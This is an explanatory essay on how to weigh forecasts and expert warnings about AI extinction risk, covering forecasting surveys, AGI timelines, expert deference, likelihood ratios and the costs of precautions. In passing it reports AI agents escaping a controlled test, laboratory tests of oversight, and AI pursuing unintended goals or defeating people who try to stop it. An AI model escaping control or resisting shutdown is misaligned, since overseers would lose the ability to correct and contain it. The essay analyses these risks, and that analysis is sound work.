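Most of the disagreement was about what happens after people build very capable AI. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned 88 per cent). They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

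The groups also began from different assumptions. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants reasoned that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans got there. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither includes a case where people built the more intelligent party.

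The gap was much smaller over a longer period. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. The concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Many who dismissed a catastrophe this century therefore still saw some danger, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

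### The expert panel of 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts (prominent AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists), along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked when an AI model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

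When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate. All three groups expected this to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from the earlier mistake. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts, but in 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. Their average forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 also rose the most, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public.

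The public expected the slowest progress and was also the least hopeful. Forty-two per cent thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. So the public's greater fear probably does not come from expecting powerful AI sooner than experts do. A person can expect slow progress and still think that today's AI is bad for jobs, schools and friendships. For example, two-thirds of the public and a similar share of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

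The public members' forecast of 2037 may not mean much, because few lay people have thought about eight-hour software tasks. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave slightly better than even odds that machines would do almost every paid task by 2028, a much bigger achievement at a much earlier date. The panel's public members may also be unusually hopeful, since a much smaller share of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that they expected AI to be good for society.

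### Human-level AI gets closer

In all four of its surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which their combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Forecast year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

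Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group it reviewed had also shortened its estimates, though it considered none of the forecasts especially reliable. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the project's dates slightly earlier again in August 2026.

The latest AI Impacts date for human-level AI is 18 years away, down from 45 years away less than nine years earlier. It is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular among earlier forecasters, and a sceptic could fairly say that human-level AI is twenty years away once again. But a forecast that always stayed twenty years ahead would not have shortened this much. The change shows that people are revising their views in response to something, even if they may be overreacting.

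The wording of the question affects these forecasts too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be nearly the same. The institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100. That question covered only mainly non-physical work and depended on when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of expert opinion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had misreported a similar question.

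None of these dates has been tested yet. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors go in different directions, but they did not in the questions about AI benchmarks.

### Why extinction forecasts cannot earn a record

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he was wrong to think that people who built careers around AI a decade ago were making a bad bet. Several of them went on to do important work at Anthropic and elsewhere. They deserve credit for foreseeing how important the technology would become, but many of AI's greatest enthusiasts foresaw that too, so foreseeing it can't show which group is right about the danger.

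The two groups in the follow-up project almost agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, yet one group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was more than 150 times the other's. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should therefore worry more if AI progresses faster than they expected, but still much less than the experts.

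Human survival to 2100 would not show which group was better calibrated either, because both consider it very likely. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies a 99.6 per cent chance that humanity avoids extinction by AI this century, and the experts' estimate of 3 per cent implies a 97 per cent chance. It would take many comparable outcomes, rather than one, to tell which estimate was more accurate.

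Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory covers AI and the society around it. The third is to trust the judgement of people with a good forecasting record, but nobody has a record on events like this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing a guess as a percentage gives it undeserved authority.

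In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that probabilities are useful even for rare and unprecedented events. Someone who says "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, whereas numbers let others compare forecasts and see who has been consistently accurate. Molly Hickman works for Metaculus, which hosts such forecasts, and had also worked on the institute's studies. Her argument is convincing for questions that events will answer within a few years, but less so for extinction, because nobody can score those forecasts.

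Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a problem for their own position, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. A government that ignores the published numbers still has to act on some view of how large the danger is, though that view may not need to be precise. One sceptical participant in the institute's project thought a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high.

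## How to weigh a warning one cannot check

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, although few have read the studies and fewer could tell whether the statistics are sound. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such beliefs are rational. A lay person can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, even without understanding the expert's reasons.

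Hardwig also argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. People who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude, poorly tested beliefs, because nobody lives long enough to master every field. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He thought a lay person may raise an objection with an expert but must let the expert judge whether it is a good one.

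This advice is sensible when the question is whether a bridge will stand, but it is harder to follow on AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, does not share that concern. Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, lay people have no way to choose between them, and must either suspend belief or settle on a view for reasons that are not rational.

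In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve this much trust even when they agree. He cites evidence that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements or chance, and that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. That seems too strong as a general claim, since experts easily beat educated members of the public in the 2022 forecasting tournament. It may well be true of predictions about extinction, which nobody has experience of making. But that would be a reason to distrust experts who dismiss the danger as well as those who warn of it, and it would not make a lay person's hunch any better.

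### Judging the experts instead of the question

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Hardwig about choosing between rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
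- their track records

All five are ways of judging the experts. The alternative is to judge the question itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that extremely unpromising because the experts have so much more training, but it also challenges Goldman's approach.

Lay people cannot check most of the premises in a technical argument, but Goldman points out that they can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to his own. Nobody needed to understand AI to see that Etzioni's poll, which asked when superintelligence would arrive, could not show that experts thought it harmless. Samuel's reply to Wiener, that machines have no will, likewise did not address Wiener's bottle factory example. The people who warn of extinction, for their part, have so far given only partial answers when Newport asks how anyone would get from today's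 systems to a superintelligent one. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may come from practice in debating, so a live debate is a poor place to look for this kind of evidence.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can judge it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. A forecast of extinction can never be checked this way, and the forecasting tournaments have so far shown no link between accuracy on other questions and any particular view of the risk. Some intermediate claims have become easy to check, though. A newspaper reader can now confirm that AI agents have escaped a controlled test. Those who expected such behaviour deserve some credit, as do those who expected engineers to regain control.

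### Which expertise bears on extinction

Credentials show that other experts think someone has mastered the methods of a field. Hinton's credentials show that he understands neural networks, but the claim that AI could kill everyone is only partly about neural networks. The argument usually needs several steps, and different people know about each step.

| Step | People with relevant experience |
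|---|---|
| Developers will build AI far more capable than people | AI researchers, technology forecasters |
| Such systems will pursue goals that nobody intended | AI safety specialists, other AI researchers |
| The systems could defeat people who tried to stop them | Computer security specialists, biologists, military planners |
| Companies and governments will not prevent this in time | Political scientists, historians, regulators |

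The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work sensibly with the people who do it. Probably nobody has contributory expertise in every row of the table. A safety specialist may have it for the row about goals and have interactional expertise for some of the other rows, and the same is true of the best-informed sceptics.

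Hardwig's 99 physicists also relied on one another, but each group's work fed into an experiment that could fail. Nobody has run an experiment that joins all the steps in the warnings about AI, so it makes sense to defer to experts one step at a time. Hinton and LeCun are both worth listening to on what neural networks can learn, but they are closer to well-informed citizens on whether governments would react in time.

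The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it but do not build it. The people who build it are fairly uncertain because they know its weak points, and those who are remote from it or hostile to it are the least certain. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that people who know a technology best will trust it most and that ignorant people will fear it. If AI follows the same pattern, some of the engineers who train the models will be more uneasy than the investors and ministers who hear about them in presentations.

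This pattern would explain why some insiders are alarmed, but it doesn't show that they are right. The curve is about whether a technology works as its makers claim. An engineer who finds that an agent often fails has reason to distrust its safeguards, but also to doubt that it could take over anything. Working closely on a system may not even make people good judges of its faults. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than their models' users at identifying the models' shortcomings. Field's survey fits the curve only loosely, because people in industry, who include many builders, were less worried than academics.

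### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills. Officials said there was no risk to health. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three-week figure came from. A lamb loses about half the caesium in its body every 12 days, and scientists believed the soil would bind the rest before new grass could absorb it. Their research was based on lowland clay, but the hills are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating it. The restrictions initially affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions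 on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after they began.

For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Brian Wynne interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, who told him about an experiment in which scientists spread a mineral on the ground to bind the caesium and fenced sheep into plots to measure the effect. The farmers had warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

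The farmers had no scientific credentials but were experts on hill sheep, and Collins and Evans use the case to argue that experience can make someone an expert without formal qualifications. The farmers also had good reason to distrust the official predictions, because they had watched scientists make promises without caveats, break them and fail to admit the mistake. Many also accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, but this suspicion was less well founded. Wynne traces the false predictions to a model based on the wrong soil. The scientists' mistake about how long the contamination would last did not show that the meat was dangerous. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 estimated that the people who ate the most of it received a yearly radiation dose of no more than about a fifth of the usual reference level.

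The scientists went wrong by applying what they knew about one kind of ground to another. Someone who concludes from today's chatbots that future systems will be easy to control may be making the same mistake, and so may a theorist who predicts how real machines will behave from a simplified model of a goal-seeking agent. Lay people can sometimes catch such errors from experience. A nurse knows how carefully a tired colleague checks a computer's advice, and the program's designers may not. But nobody has experience with superintelligence comparable to these farmers' experience with sheep, so the case supports giving lay judgement much more weight on AI in hospitals than on the risk of extinction.

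Nisbet reports that the farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty. A layperson can look for the same qualities in an AI expert, for example by checking whether the expert has ever said what evidence would change their mind.

### What one warning is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a warning supports the claim that a danger is real. It is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of the warning if it is not. To update their belief, a person multiplies the odds they gave the danger before the warning by this ratio.

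Suppose a reader gives a danger a 1 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99. An expert then warns of it, and the reader thinks such a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 99, and the probability rises to about 2.9 per cent. If four more experts independently give equally informative warnings, the odds triple each time and reach 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent. But if those four are only repeating the first expert, the probability stays at about 2.9 per cent.

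Goldman proves this with the example of a guru and his followers. For two experts, X and Y, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X's warning multiplied by this fraction:

P(Y warns, given that X warns and the danger is real) / P(Y warns, given that X warns and the danger is not real)

A follower who always copies the guru will agree whether the guru is right or wrong. Both probabilities in the fraction are therefore 1, so the fraction is 1 and the follower's warning adds no evidence. Goldman shows that a less devoted follower may add none either. If Y repeats 40 per cent of what X says, regardless of whether it is true, the fraction is still 1. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong.

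Most real cases fall in between. If each of the four later warnings multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the five together would raise the probability from 1 to about 5.9 per cent.

A ratio of 3 may also be too high for the first warning. Scientists have been warning of machine takeover since 1951, when no computer was capable of it, so some would evidently warn whether or not the danger was close. If 60 per cent of experts would warn of a real danger and 50 per cent would warn of an imaginary one, the ratio is only 1.2, and a single warning raises a probability of 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

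Readers are also much more likely to hear about experts who warn than about those who stay silent. Suppose there are 100 experts who make up their minds independently, and each has a 3 per cent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 1 per cent chance if it is not. A reader who hears a warning from one of them, chosen at random, should triple the odds that the danger is real. But a reader who learns that this expert was the only one of the 100 to warn should lower the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, because if the danger were real, three experts would warn on average. Open dismissals also lower the probability. Five independent dismissals, each three times as likely if there is no danger, would exactly cancel the five warnings that raised the probability to 71 per cent.

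### How independent the warnings about AI are

The best-known warnings share origins, since Bostrom's builds on Wiener's and Good's. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction agreed to one sentence that somebody else had written, so counting each signature as a separate warning would be a serious mistake.

But learning an argument from someone else is different from copying their conclusion. Goldman allows that a second expert adds evidence if he listens to the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws the first never considered, and agrees only after failing to find a good one. Hinton and Bengio are plausible examples. They had made their names by building neural networks, so they had good reason to look for faults in an argument that made their life's work seem dangerous. People who entered the field because the argument had already convinced them are a less clear case. Most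 of the safety specialists in Field's survey came through one fellowship, and many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to effective altruism meetings.

The dismissals are not obviously more independent than the warnings, since many repeat the comparison with films or the charge that the warnings are marketing. Goldman argues that outnumbering evolutionary biologists would not make creationists more credible, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. Each side of the AI dispute would probably compare the other to the creationists.

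Measuring independence is difficult even in better-organised fields. Pirtle (2010) concludes that the significance of agreement among climate models depends on how independent the models are of one another, which nobody had yet worked out. Climate scientists can at least inspect their models, but nobody can trace how a few thousand AI researchers formed their opinions after years of reading the same papers and meeting at the same conferences.

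Evidence that doesn't depend on the argument is more clearly independent. The coin experiment, the laboratory tests of oversight and the escape of OpenAI's agents would all have happened even if Bostrom had never written a book. They support intermediate steps, such as the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but provide little direct evidence about extinction. The many warnings can fairly be counted as a handful of partly independent ones. That is enough to take them more seriously than a single eccentric's warning, but not nearly enough to multiply by three for every name on a list.

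### Combining numerical estimates

When experts give probabilities instead of warnings, readers often want one figure for the whole group. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The table shows three ways of combining these estimates and how each result shifts when one estimate changes. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

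| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| The highest rises to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The 50% expert drops out | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |

Depending on the type of average, a campaigner could truthfully say that the original five experts put the risk at 15 per cent, and a sceptic that they put it at 4 per cent. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates and is almost the same whether the lowest is one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extremes at both ends, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes it zero. The median is not affected by how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the middle.

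Which of the three to use depends on the purpose. The mean is right if a reader believes that exactly one of the five experts has the right probability but has no idea which one. If all five are making rough judgements from the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether they account for new shared evidence before or after combining their estimates. The median is sensible when some people may have answered carelessly, as in large surveys.

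All three methods produce a figure between the lowest and highest estimates, which would be wrong if the experts had separate evidence. If the five independent experts in the earlier example each began at 1 per cent and learned a different fact that tripled the odds, each would report 2.9 per cent. Any average of their reports would also be 2.9 per cent, but someone who knew all five facts would say 71 per cent. Whether to average the experts' estimates or combine their evidence by multiplying therefore matters far more than which average to use. For AI, something close to averaging seems right, since most of the experts have read much the same arguments and results.

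The last row of the table also shows how much the mean depends on whom the organisers invite. Removing one worried expert cuts it by more than half, so it is worth asking how they chose the group before considering what it concluded.

### Interests and resignations

Hardwig thinks a lay person may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying. He says bias matters less between experts because they can test one another's arguments, whereas a lay person has to take them on trust. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of this difference may have come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but it would be naive to ignore the difference.

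People on both sides of the AI dispute have something to gain. Companies may warn of danger for commercial reasons, but a company that sells chips or wants to release its next model on time gains when people think the danger is imaginary. Universities and charities can gain too. Goldman points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders find this very hard to detect. Many safety researchers depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and some of their critics have built an audience by mocking that fear.

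Evidence of bias should lead people to ignore a warning, but it shouldn't lead them to believe the opposite. If a chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not his product was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who put the chance of danger at 1 per cent before the warning should keep it there. People who say "he's only raising money" often conclude that there is no danger, which would follow only if he were more likely to issue the warning when his product was safe.

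Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Amodei's call for a slowdown is mostly against his interest, though a company near the front might not mind a pause that stopped others from catching up. A resignation can be stronger evidence, because few people would give up a large salary or valuable shares for a claim they thought was false.

Even so, a resignation like Coxon's is much better evidence of sincerity than of danger. Suppose that sincere alarm among employees is twice as common when the danger is real as when it is not, and that a costly resignation proves the person is sincere. The resignation still only doubles the odds of danger, which raises a 1 per cent probability to about 2 per cent. The money the employee gave up rules out lying but not error, and people have given up everything they owned because they wrongly believed the world was about to end.

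Someone who resigns publicly can also give up less than it seems, since he may gain a book contract or a new career. Most of his colleagues stay, though their silence is weak evidence of safety when they would lose so much by leaving. A departing employee can help the public more by describing what he saw than by describing how frightened he is, because other experts can then check whether what he saw justifies the fear.

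### Acting without being sure

A government has to act on some view of the danger even while experts disagree, but people don't have to believe that a disaster will happen to take sensible precautions against it. They can multiply the probability of the disaster by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that a precaution would remove. If the result is larger than the cost of the precaution, it is worth taking.

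Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and either of two measures would halve its probability. Independent testing of new models costs $10 billion, and a long halt to development costs $10 trillion. On these invented figures, testing is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.02 per cent, and the halt if it is above 20 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability at 0.38 per cent and AI experts put it at 3 per cent. Testing is worth its cost at either estimate, and the halt is not. Disagreement over the exact probability hardly affects the case for cheap measures, though it matters a great deal for expensive ones.

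The weak point of this calculation is its estimate of the loss. A hundred trillion dollars is about a year of the world's economic output, which seems too low a value for the human race. If the loss were a thousand times larger, a probability of only 0.02 per cent would justify the halt, and if it included all the people who might live in the future, almost any probability would. Critics of precaution object that anyone could then dictate policy by describing a big enough disaster. A campaigner who claimed that radio broadcasts would attract hostile aliens could demand an end to all broadcasting, and could offset any doubts about the claim by raising the predicted number of deaths.

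One answer is that a frightening story isn't evidence. The campaigner would tell it whether or not the aliens existed, so the story's likelihood ratio is 1, and adding details makes it less probable. The case for AI risk has evidence behind it, including laboratory results, a real escape and the estimates of many researchers who had no special interest in the subject. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would mean about 30 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. The objection is strong against a risk of one in a billion, but a risk of one in 260 justifies attention without any exaggeration of the loss.

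Another answer is that precautions can cause disasters too. Moravec, and Good in his earlier writing, thought that humanity might need very intelligent machines to survive. A halt in one country might also let a less careful country take the lead. Someone who counts every imaginable loss from building AI must also count every imaginable loss from not building it. Unless there is better evidence for one set of losses than the other, their enormous size is little help to governments in deciding what to do. This weakens the argument for a halt much more than the argument for testing, because testing would preserve most of AI's benefits.

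Governments could instead ignore any risk below some fixed probability. This rule would be easy to apply, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and a company could avoid it by splitting one large risk into many small ones. A thousand separate experiments, each with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, together carry a risk of about 1 per cent.

How easily a measure can be reversed also matters. Storing the swine flu vaccine would have committed the government to much less than vaccinating everyone. A requirement to report incidents, or to keep a tested means of shutting agents down, can lapse if the danger never appears. Extinction can't be reversed, which is the best reason for acting early, but some precautions would be hard to reverse too. An international agency with the power to inspect every large data centre might well outlast the danger it was meant to prevent.
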